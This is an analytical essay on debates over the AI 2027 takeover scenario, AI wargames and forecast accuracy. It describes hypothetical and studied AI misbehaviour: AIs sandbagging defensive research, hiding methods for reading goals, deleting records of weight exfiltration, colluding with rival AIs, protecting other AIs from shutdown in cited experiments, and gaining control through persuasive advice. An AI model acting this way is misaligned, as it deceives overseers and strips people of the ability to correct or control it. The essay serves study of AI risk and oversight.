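In Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo reposts the essay with his comments and accepts part of the criticism. He writes that history is usually messy and that the team was under pressure to keep the scenario short and simple, so a long war might be more realistic than a single strike. He still expects people to lose the war, because an AI that its company and the US government both trust would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

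He gives France as an example. Even if no superintelligence could hack the French power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the factories of the world's two largest economies. Filters and secure code block some ways of killing people, but they don't stop an AI from taking over the government, the factories and the army. Buterin therefore has a better case against the sudden extinction in *AI 2027* than against the takeover that comes before it.

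Kokotajlo also denies that the cures for cancer contradict the rest of the story. He imagines that during 2028 the leading AIs and their companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. Nearly all the new medicine then comes from OpenBrain's AIs, DeepCent's AIs or models derived from them, and these are working together against people. In the race ending, the world's second-strongest AI is working with the strongest, rather than installing sensors and filters to protect people from it, as Buterin assumed it would.

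Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the post that if one of the defensive technologies stood in the way of the takeover, the AIs could simply fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take off, doubted that AIs could hold back ideas for defences without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would suggest that it was holding back, and the staff could train it not to.

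Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain's AI could fund and publicize many defensive projects but leave out the few that would really stop it. He compared this to OpenAI today. Many people would like OpenAI to limit its own power, and outside experts could list ten good ways to do it. OpenAI isn't doing most of them, but this doesn't convince the public that the company is evil, because people don't agree that a well-meaning company would do exactly those ten things.

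Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought the comparison was unfair because OpenBrain has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He thought a better parallel would be the whole US government and most of society putting pressure on OpenAI, which would have a large effect. Kokotajlo agreed that this applied if all of OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining that its leaders trusted the AI and were busy worrying about competitors, terrorists and China.

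In *AI 2027*, the safety team catches Agent-4 holding back, but in the race ending the committee keeps using it anyway. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't put that much effort into checking.

Buterin's personal AI analysts don't exist in the race ending, because nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A few academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but Kokotajlo expects that to be too late, and he expects OpenBrain's AI to interfere with their work through regulation or distraction. Politicians couldn't use DeepCent's AI instead, since it is also misaligned and no American leader would trust it.

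Lifland thought it would matter more whether people could tell by 2028 if an AI was aligned. An AI that was only somewhat superhuman might work out how to read other AIs' goals and then have to hide the method for a long time, which could be difficult. In the slowdown ending, researchers discover that Agent-4 is hiding such a method.

Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked why, if defensive AI tends to keep ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis. He added that even after Covid-19, governments didn't stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous. These examples show that people often don't build defences they could build. They are weaker evidence about defences that companies can sell, such as protection against hacking and fraud.

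A rogue AI would be preparing too. One commenter suggested that it could design a virus that gets through whatever filters people have installed, or make preparing for disaster look foolish so that few people bother. Buterin would have to answer that different towns and countries would use different equipment, so a rogue AI would have no single defence to beat.

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree most clearly about which kind of defence is better. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves, because hunting requires a central power that watches everyone, which a rogue AI could take over. Kokotajlo points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones never are.

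His rule would leave people exposed to a single failure at the top, which Buterin fears. But the armour isn't available yet, and Kokotajlo doubts anyone could finish it during an intelligence explosion. Both men accept that people would have more time to prepare if AI improved more slowly. Buterin suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware, partly because the technology for securing chips would also help inspectors check them. He warns against exempting the armed forces because he considers military projects the main source of risk.

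Buterin also thinks that keeping all strong models secret increases the danger, because defence fails when one developer is far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agrees, and also agrees that it is a mistake to build one dominant AI and trust it to be aligned. He wants governments to regulate the most advanced AI jointly, in an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council. Another reader, Yonathan Arbel, noted that users already strip the safety training from openly published models, so publishing a model helps attackers as well as defenders.

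Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, with a page on defences that people could start building at once, a page on where events diverge from the original, and up to three pages on how the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent fail to take over although political leaders trust them. He predicted that Buterin would struggle with the dates, because the protective tools would have to exist before anyone knew how to build them. A reader, shanzson, took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, arguing that people may underestimate humanity's ability to coordinate and defend itself.

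### How far behind can a defender be?

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but he thinks an aligned AI six months behind would probably lose. The stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one hadn't considered, or sabotage its defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during the intelligence explosion. But he expects the extra work of aligning a model to delay a company by more than three months, so the careful company would fall out of that group.

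Davidson thinks a six-month lag needn't be fatal, because a takeover requires factories, robots and power stations that take years to build, and defences take years too. The dates in *AI 2027* partly support him, since about two and a half years pass between Agent-5's arrival and the biological attack. A rival with an aligned model six months after Agent-5 would still have about two years to install filters and warn governments. But an AI seems able to gain political influence much faster than it can build factories. Agent-5 advises the Cabinet by then, and if it had already persuaded Washington to shut the rival down or merge it with OpenBrain, the rival couldn't use those two years.

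Davidson concludes that people should be happier with a world in which only one company solves alignment, and less willing to merge all AI development into one project. A merger before anyone knows whose AI is trustworthy could shut down the only company that has solved alignment.

Veld's scenario, which appeared six months after this exchange, gives the companies roughly the conditions Kokotajlo asked for. Elaris, the careful company, still needs both a competitor's research and a President's order to catch up, so a small gap at the start may not be enough.

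### The same mistake in every model

Even a close race between developers doesn't protect people if every company makes the same mistake. Demski argued that having hundreds or thousands of leading companies might help less than it seems, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. He added that data contamination can already make one AI behave like another. Models train partly on internet text, some of which other models wrote.

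The earlier figure of 66%, for the chance that at least one of three companies aligns its model when each has a 30% chance, depends heavily on the assumption that they succeed or fail independently. Their outcomes might instead be independent only half the time. The other half, alignment would depend on something all the companies share, such as a standard training method, so they would all succeed or all fail together.

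| Number of companies | Independent | Share one fate half the time | Always share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% | 30% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 65% | 30% |

In the middle column, going from one company to three raises the chance by 18 percentage points, while going from ten to thirty raises it by one. The chance never exceeds 65%, however many companies there are. A government that wanted rival companies to provide protection would do better to encourage different training methods than to license twenty more companies that all used the same one.

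Nobody knows how much real developers' mistakes overlap. In experiments by Potter and colleagues, every company's model sometimes protected another AI from shutdown, which gives some reason for concern. This is evidence that the models share a habit, which could come from the human writing they all learned from, but not that they share a long-term goal.

Two AIs could both be misaligned and still want incompatible things. A fault in the usual training method might make every company's model care about something other than people, but that something could differ from model to model. These AIs might bargain with one another, as they do in the scenarios, but each would also have something to gain by exposing the others.

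Finnveden considered whether a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units and no single AI commanded the whole army. He found it plausible that a government would want this, but thought it would fail if all the systems were misaligned and worked together. Kokotajlo doubted that the US government would try, because separate systems would slow the arms race with China. He also noted that by 2028 in the race ending, officials think they have good evidence that OpenBrain's AI is safe, and that the AI would be lobbying to keep the contract.

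Davidson was more hopeful, because only one misaligned AI needs to report the rest. People can openly offer it a reward and back the promise with contracts and courts, which AIs plotting to break the law can't use to enforce their own deals. An AI that wanted only a modest amount of resources might find this attractive. A more ambitious AI might accept nothing less than a large share of the future, and Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer that, even if it would prevent a takeover.

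One user, Thane Ruthenis, rejected such deals entirely, arguing that people couldn't check whether a superintelligence was keeping its word, and that any tool it gave them for checking would be unreliable. The objection applies to a deal that leaves the AI in charge of the world's defences. It applies less to buying information, because people could pay after confirming what the AI had told them.

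People would still have to judge one AI's accusation against another. Finnveden expects that beyond some level of ability, people won't be able to tell which of several quarrelling AIs is lying. Davidson thinks some evidence would be simple enough for anyone to understand, such as records showing that an AI had tried to copy its weights elsewhere, or that it knew an answer and withheld it. A rogue AI might delete such records, though, as Agent-4 does. Davidson accepts that a misaligned AI would choose plans too complicated for a rival to explain to people, but points out that this would leave it fewer plans to choose from.

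## What have wargames found, and what can a game or a story show?

In *AI 2027*, the same few writers chose the OpenBrain committee's 6–4 vote, the reasons for it and the AI's response. In a tabletop exercise, each player tries to get what their own character wants. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives this as a reason to run such exercises, since the stories they produce are "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that no character passes up an obviously better move to suit the plot.

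### Intelligence Rising

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed from an unstructured role-play in 2019. Three of them ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three noticed.

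Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart with four levels. The technology at the top of the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams decide without knowing what the others will do, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out all the results together, using dice and scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

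Nobody plays the AI in the game, and when a team deploys a top-level system, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. The AI therefore can't behave well for several turns and then attack, or make a deal with a rival team's AI.

The players knew more about AI than most people do. In 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and other groups arranged the rest.

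The company teams nearly always raced each other when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research effort into making AI more capable. Near the end they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game the facilitator asked the deploying team whether it wanted to delay, but no team delayed because of immediate safety concerns.

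Some players did pause earlier, before anyone had a top-level system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these games often ended better, though they admit that such caution may be less realistic. The timing seems important because a team that has spent the whole game trying to build a system finds it very hard to leave it switched off. OpenBrain's committee has the same difficulty with Agent-4 in the race ending.

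In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reached the top level on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 49% of the time, and three would all be safe 34% of the time. The rules make additional AIs dangerous, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a deck of cards. In Veld's variant of *AI 2027*, one mostly aligned AI holds off two misaligned ones. Intelligence Rising can't show which picture is right, because its designers had to choose one before anybody played.

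The race also led to fighting between countries. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing, and in quite a few games the losing side launched a cyberattack or a military strike to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events and sometimes erased a team's lead on the last turn. In about a third of the more recent games, China attacked Taiwan, mainly to control its chip factories.

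After years of running these games, the facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI. They came to think that the United States and China would each need a credible promise that it could keep its own system of government, whoever won. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, as long as Western countries kept their autonomy.

In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI together, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it was keeping its promise. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was cheating. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and signed a treaty with strict inspection. Even then, the facilitator typically rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

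American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, although it is a turning point in both *AI 2027* and Veld's variant. Late in the game the companies were so rich and influential that the government usually settled for a partnership, and the companies often still decided when to deploy. But this may reflect the game's rules as much as American politics. When the US team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator made the team pass extra checks, which stood for opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. The scenario writers assume that a frightened President would get past these obstacles, while the game's designers assume that they would often stop him.

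### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a different kind of exercise in its "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Participants act as the President's national security advisers, discussing what a crisis means and recommending a response. RAND describes no player for the AI or for China, so nobody tries to counter the response.

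*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Participants first learn that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asks for government support, saying it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often wanted more investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed mainly about how to handle China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American research or obstruct China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

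The six groups in the RAND exercise faced the same crisis, and much of their advice depended on what participants already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would get a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. In *AI 2027*, the White House also has to decide how much a small lead is worth. The exercise suggests that officials wouldn't agree on the answer, and that who attends the meeting could decide the policy.

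*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run four times by RAND, in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack around the world. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A response that makes sense against China could be disastrous if an AI is trying to start a war between China and the United States, as U3 does in Clymer's story.

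Many participants thought the government's present capabilities wouldn't be enough. They said that if the attacker was a rogue AI, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread to so many systems. This judgment applies to the scenario they were given, in which RAND's designers had decided how far the agents had spread. It still supports preparing earlier. The participants asked for faster ways to analyse an attack, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan that officials could follow from the first day.

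The largest set of exercises is about people misusing AI rather than AI takeover. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus that causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

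Participants disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Buterin recommends similar defences against a rogue AI, and they would be worth having even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

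### When somebody plays the AI

In the AI Futures Project's wargame, one person plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took that role in a session with about a dozen people. Others played the President and a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that a member of the *AI 2027* team ran the session, and that AI in the game improved at the speed *AI 2027* forecasts.

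Adler began by rolling dice to determine what his AI valued, because the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make an AI want what its developer intends. The roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The possible results in other sessions have included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

When a wargame sets the AI's goals at random and reveals them only to the person playing the AI, everyone else has to guess them, as in real life. The organisers choose the odds, so their view of how hard alignment is affects the results. An organiser who thinks aligned AIs are rare will produce more games with a dangerous AI, and more takeovers, even if the players behave in the same way.

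One participant played two of these games. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, much like Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it wanted to avoid both human extinction and American dominance. The other players acted as they expected their characters would, and the AIs won easily. Readers argued about the few large AI factions in this second game.

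The participant explained the difference by what each country could expect without a deal. The United States has more compute and more influence abroad, so if negotiations fail, it can keep racing and will probably beat China, though it runs some risk that the AIs take over. China would therefore accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. But a worried China has almost nothing to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't care much about takeover.

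Whether the United States and China could reach a deal depends heavily on how likely Washington thinks a takeover is, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that Washington expects to get everything if it races and no takeover happens, and that a deal would remove the danger. If it thinks the risk of takeover is 10%, it will want more than 90% of the future, which China would probably refuse because it is trying to avoid American dominance. If Washington thinks the risk is 60%, it will prefer any deal that gives it more than 40%, which leaves plenty of room for a bargain. China could therefore do more by convincing the Americans that the danger is real than by making a better offer.

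The Chinese player might also have tried to make racing look worse, for example by threatening American data centres. Kokotajlo thought that China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier, although he agreed that its position was difficult. He wanted to play the game again to see whether China could win. The participant pointed out that the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. In the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

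The AI in "Optimal China" wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The AI also gained influence by giving advice. Once AIs were good enough, everyone who mattered needed an AI adviser to keep up with the others, and the AIs took advantage of every conflict between humans.

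In the participant's view, this could make even an obedient AI dangerous. The AI would follow its developer's written rules and let people correct it, but the people who write the rules would take its advice and gradually rewrite the rules to suit it. A developer that checked only whether the AI obeyed would never see anything wrong. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 also gains influence through advice, but it has secret plans from the start.

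The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. This is a serious doubt because early takeover in the games depends on persuasion. If real officials often ignored their AI advisers, or if rival countries' advisers contradicted each other in public, an AI with ordinary research skills would have much more trouble taking over.

In the "Optimal China" game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which suddenly made Taiwan more important. The main scenarios don't explore this effect. Suppose Taiwan's factories make 3% as much compute each month as the world already has. If strikes destroy three-quarters of the existing compute, a month's production equals 12% of what remains, and whoever controls the factories can rebuild much faster than anyone else. The participant noted that a new kind of AI that needed different chips could have a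 similar effect without a war.

### How much can a game prove?

| Exercise | Runs | Who played | Who decided what the AI would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Mostly people with some knowledge of AI | Dice and the facilitator | Varied endings, and no team delayed deployment over immediate safety concerns |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Participants acting as US presidential advisers | RAND's scenario | Advice split over whether to race China or seek an understanding |
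| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Participants acting as US presidential advisers | RAND's scenario | Many doubted that an effective response was possible |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and experts | RAND's scenario | Top priority was biological surveillance |
| AI Futures game with an American-led pause | 1 | One person per role or group | A player whose goals came from a random draw | Humans won easily |
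| AI Futures game "Optimal China" | 1 | One person per role or group | A player whose goals came from a random draw | AIs won easily |

A single game can show that something could happen and suggest why, but it is very weak evidence of how often it would. Even if all four runs of Robot Insurgency had ended the same way, the true rate among similar groups could easily be as low as 50%. The two AI Futures games also differed in their players and in whatever goals the AI drew, so we can't be sure that the change of government caused the different result. The bargaining argument is a better reason to believe it did, and that argument doesn't depend on the games.

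Intelligence Rising has enough games to support a stronger claim, that teams of this kind almost never delay deployment. If they delayed 7% of the time, forty games in a row without a delay would happen only about one time in twenty. The result is more striking because many of the players were already worried about AI safety and raced anyway.

But a real chief executive who deploys an unsafe AI might die, while a player only loses a game. The players had also come to see what happens when someone builds transformative AI, and a team that delayed on the last turn would have missed the ending. A real company has more to lose from delaying, too, because the delay could ruin it. We can't tell from these 43 games whether real executives would be more careful than the players.

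Most of the other patterns in Intelligence Rising are less certain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report that something happened "often" or "usually", without a count. The facilitators filled in a post-game report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence is their memory of games they had designed and run themselves. They had also compared notes over the years, so their three accounts aren't independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of these limitations.

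Some of the findings also follow from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The finding that government policy was slow and mostly reactive partly reflects this design. The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, to show players that it might surprise them and to keep the world politics familiar. They later found that this faster pace had matched events better than their estimates. This counts in the game's favour, but the comparison covers only the years to 2024 and is little evidence of how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research.

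The AI Futures games start from the fast schedule in *AI 2027*. A game that gives governments nine months can't show whether they would manage better with nine years. People who expect slower progress could learn more by playing the same game with a slower schedule and seeing which results change.

Role-playing brings in other errors. Players of Intelligence Rising, mostly from Europe and the United States, were much more comfortable playing Western characters than Chinese ones. They generally played China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety, but this mainly shows what Western players think of China. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The game also had no independent start-ups as players, though small companies turned out to make many of the best products.

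Adler says that a real superintelligence would think of better plans than his. A human player therefore probably understates what an AI could do with hacking or strategy, even if the game exaggerates its persuasiveness. The facilitator has a similar problem, because they have to decide within minutes whether a clever and unexpected plan would work. One participant who played an AI Futures game for more than six hours wished the results depended less on such quick decisions, and thought a different game had taught about as much in an hour and a half.

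The games also give very little evidence about bargains between rival AIs. Most have no AI player. When one person plays all the AIs, that person knows what every AI wants and whether it intends to keep its word. This removes both of Fearon's reasons for war, hidden information and promises that nobody can trust. A better test would give each developer's AI a different player, keep each player's goals secret from the others and let the players lie.

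### Details make a story less likely

Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to happen. Suppose a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of going the way the writer says, given everything that came before. The chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% each, the chance is about 35% for ten turning points and 12% for twenty. Veld's scenario depends on a long run of such turning points.

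The AI Futures Project warns that writing a detailed scenario can make its writers overconfident. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely because it is easy to picture. A scenario also hides how sure its writers are, because they must choose whether the government takes over the companies even if they put the chance at 38%.

A story that is unlikely as a whole can still contain plausible claims. Even if one month's events turn out differently, a company might still use an AI it suspects, or two AIs might still make a deal. Readers should ask which details the conclusion depends on. The hospital in Veld's story could have been a power station without changing much, but his ending would be very different if Agent-4 couldn't escape.

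Another approach is to write several stories at once. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of several, and it left out any new British policy so that officials can test their own ideas against each scenario. Using several scenarios helps a government avoid planning for a single path, but it gives up what *AI 2027* does best, which is to follow one chain of decisions far enough to find out where it leads.

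### Shared writers and borrowed endings

Stories that reach the same conclusion may not be independent evidence for it. *AI 2027* and Veld's variant both end with a bargain that Consensus-1 enforces, but Veld borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and two of that scenario's writers advised him. Veld himself can't tell whether the likeness reflects more than a lack of imagination.

Suppose a writer would end a story with a bargain between rival AIs 80% of the time if such AIs really would make one, and 40% of the time if they wouldn't. A reader who starts out thinking a bargain is 50% likely should move to 67% after reading one story that ends in a bargain, and to 80% after a second that a different writer produced independently. But if the second writer had read the first story and would have copied its ending equally often whether or not rival AIs would really bargain, the reader should stay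 at 67%.

Veld's case is somewhere in between. The two other endings he tried and abandoned are a little independent evidence, since he could have found that one worked. But he might have missed a solution that someone who had never read *AI 2027* would have found.

The exercises and the written scenarios have influenced one another. The *AI 2027* team drew on its own exercises to write its scenario, and Adler's session then used the finished scenario's pace of AI progress. Kokotajlo judged Veld's story partly by what happens in those exercises, and the Centre for Future Generations consulted the *AI 2027* project while writing its five futures. If *AI 2027* is wrong about how AIs bargain or how fast they improve, the same mistake could appear in all of these and look like confirmation.

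Intelligence Rising is a better check, because its designers built the structured version more than five years before *AI 2027* appeared. Its games also feature stolen models, late spending on safety, and companies that side with their own governments, which is some reason to think these events don't depend on Kokotajlo's team. The two groups disagree about the Defense Production Act, and the game can't test Consensus-1. The check also isn't fully independent, because the facilitators recruited players largely by word of mouth among people already interested in AI risk.

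### Stories as tests of plans

A story can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true, because writing it exposes gaps in a plan. The AI Futures Project asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and what each government or company would do to get around the policy.

Many people want the United States to "win the race" to AGI with China. The essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do then. Suppose it gets AGI a year before China, and China responds by racing to catch up. The United States could use the year to hack Chinese projects, bomb them, sell China access to its AGI or enjoy faster growth. Someone who hasn't chosen one of these options doesn't yet have a plan, and each could lead to a very different result.

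AI Futures Project applies the same test to laws that would make AI companies pay for the damage they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide in October whether to keep using an AI it suspects while a competitor is two months behind. A law passed the year before might have prevented some careless releases, but it wouldn't help much with that decision. AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still be worthwhile for other reasons. The law's advocates might be worried about criminals who misuse AI in a world where courts still work. If they wrote out that scenario, critics could argue about whether it is likely.

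The test also changed the group's own plan. While writing what became Plan A, the team wanted the United States and China to pause AI before either had a superhuman programmer. They then realised that inspectors would need equipment that mostly didn't exist yet, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. Writing his variant also made Veld think such equipment mattered more than he had supposed.

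A plausible story in which a plan succeeds isn't enough reason to adopt the plan. AI Futures Project compares such a story to the drawings and costs in a building bid. A client should expect them from every bidder, but wouldn't hire a firm just for submitting them. The group also recommends testing a plan against other plausible futures, since even a writer's best guess may be unlikely to come true.

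One reader objected to asking whether every character is following their incentives, because real leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. The reader thought a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy even if the national interest hadn't changed. AI Futures Project had partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, acknowledging that people don't always act in their own interests and asking writers to give the reason when a character doesn't. Games of Intelligence Rising suggest that this is hard to do well. Players portrayed newly elected Republican presidents very differently, and what happened to earlier agreements often depended on the portrayal.

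## Have speed, narrow leads and race pressure turned out as the scenarios assumed?

Critics of *AI 2027* and the scenarios that followed it mainly dispute three assumptions: that AI will soon speed up AI research many times over, that one developer will be several months ahead of the rest, and that no developer will stop while a rival is close behind. As of October 2026, there is evidence on all three, but the least on the first, which matters most.

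### Why speed makes a short lead matter

Lifland explained on AXRP how the *AI 2027* team estimated the time from an AI that outdoes the best programmers to superintelligence. They divided it into steps between four stages: the superhuman programmer, an AI that also beats the best researchers at "research taste" (the ability to choose which experiments to run), one with far better taste than any human, and one far better than people at nearly all mental work. For each step, they guessed how long the company's researchers would need without the new AI, then divided that by how much the AI speeds up research. As Lifland roughly remembered it, people would need about three years to get from the superhuman programmer to the superhuman researcher. The programmer made research five times faster, so the step took about seven months.

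How much a lead matters depends on when AI speeds up research and by how much. *AI 2027* puts the speed-up at 1.5 times in early 2026, when a two-month lead would equal three months of human work. A rival could make that up with one good idea or one stolen file. At a fivefold speed-up, the same lead equals ten months of human work, and at the speeds OpenBrain reaches late in 2027, it equals years.

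### Errors in the timeline model

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the code behind the forecast. One of the forecast's two methods extends a trend that METR measures, the length of task, counted in human working time, that an AI can finish reliably. The team gave about 40% of the weight to a curve that starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on) add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity by then, whatever length it started from. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman programmer before the end of 2029, even if that required trillion-year tasks.

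The team gave roughly another 40% to an ordinary exponential curve, then added a speed-up from AI-assisted research that made this curve bend upwards too. titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit the past measurements. Depending on the curve, the superhuman programmer would arrive in less than a year, later, or never.

The AI 2027 team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published late in 2025, reports the effect of fixing those mistakes and a few that the team found itself. Lifland's median date for the superhuman programmer moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing one bug that titotal found moved the median by nine months on its own.

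Lifland also told AXRP that the old model contained a conceptual mistake. It assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the speed of progress. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so even an AI that sped up research a millionfold would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limit.

The team kept the faster-than-exponential curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on task length, which an exponential curve can't reach in finite time. It also argues that planning and correcting mistakes help with all long tasks, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. Both arguments seem reasonable to a point, but neither gives a date. The interviewer asked Lifland whether someone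 with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the take-off in 2045. He called this "an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting".

titotal was most bothered that people were basing life decisions on the model. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the question, since deciding whether to start law school means betting on an answer.

### How the forecast has done so far

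In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
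| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the top American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

Some of the shortfall on programming may come from flaws in the test. OpenAI audited the problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct answers, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*. Those faulty problems make up about a sixth of the set. The length of coding task that AIs can finish grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which version of the prediction is used. The lower figure is based on a graph that the team had published with an error, and titotal had noticed that the graph didn't match the code.

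The most important shortfall is in how much AI speeds up its own development. The team now thinks the story's starting estimate was too high, and that the real speed-up reached about that level by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, other forecasters also overestimated that year's test scores, but this gave them little reason to change their views.

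In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. AI progress may have sped up, but the team had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had come out low. Revenue has run ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* has its leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic had already passed that (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The team is grading its own predictions on measures it chose, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the direction of the misses.

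At 75% of the story's speed, some company would have an "automated coder" by mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's other estimates are a little later. In one, AI makes programmers twice as fast today, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to the spring of 2028. Methods that use revenue and task length gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because they agreed. The agreement is only a modest reason for confidence, since the same few people guessed the inputs and all three methods use the same projections of compute.

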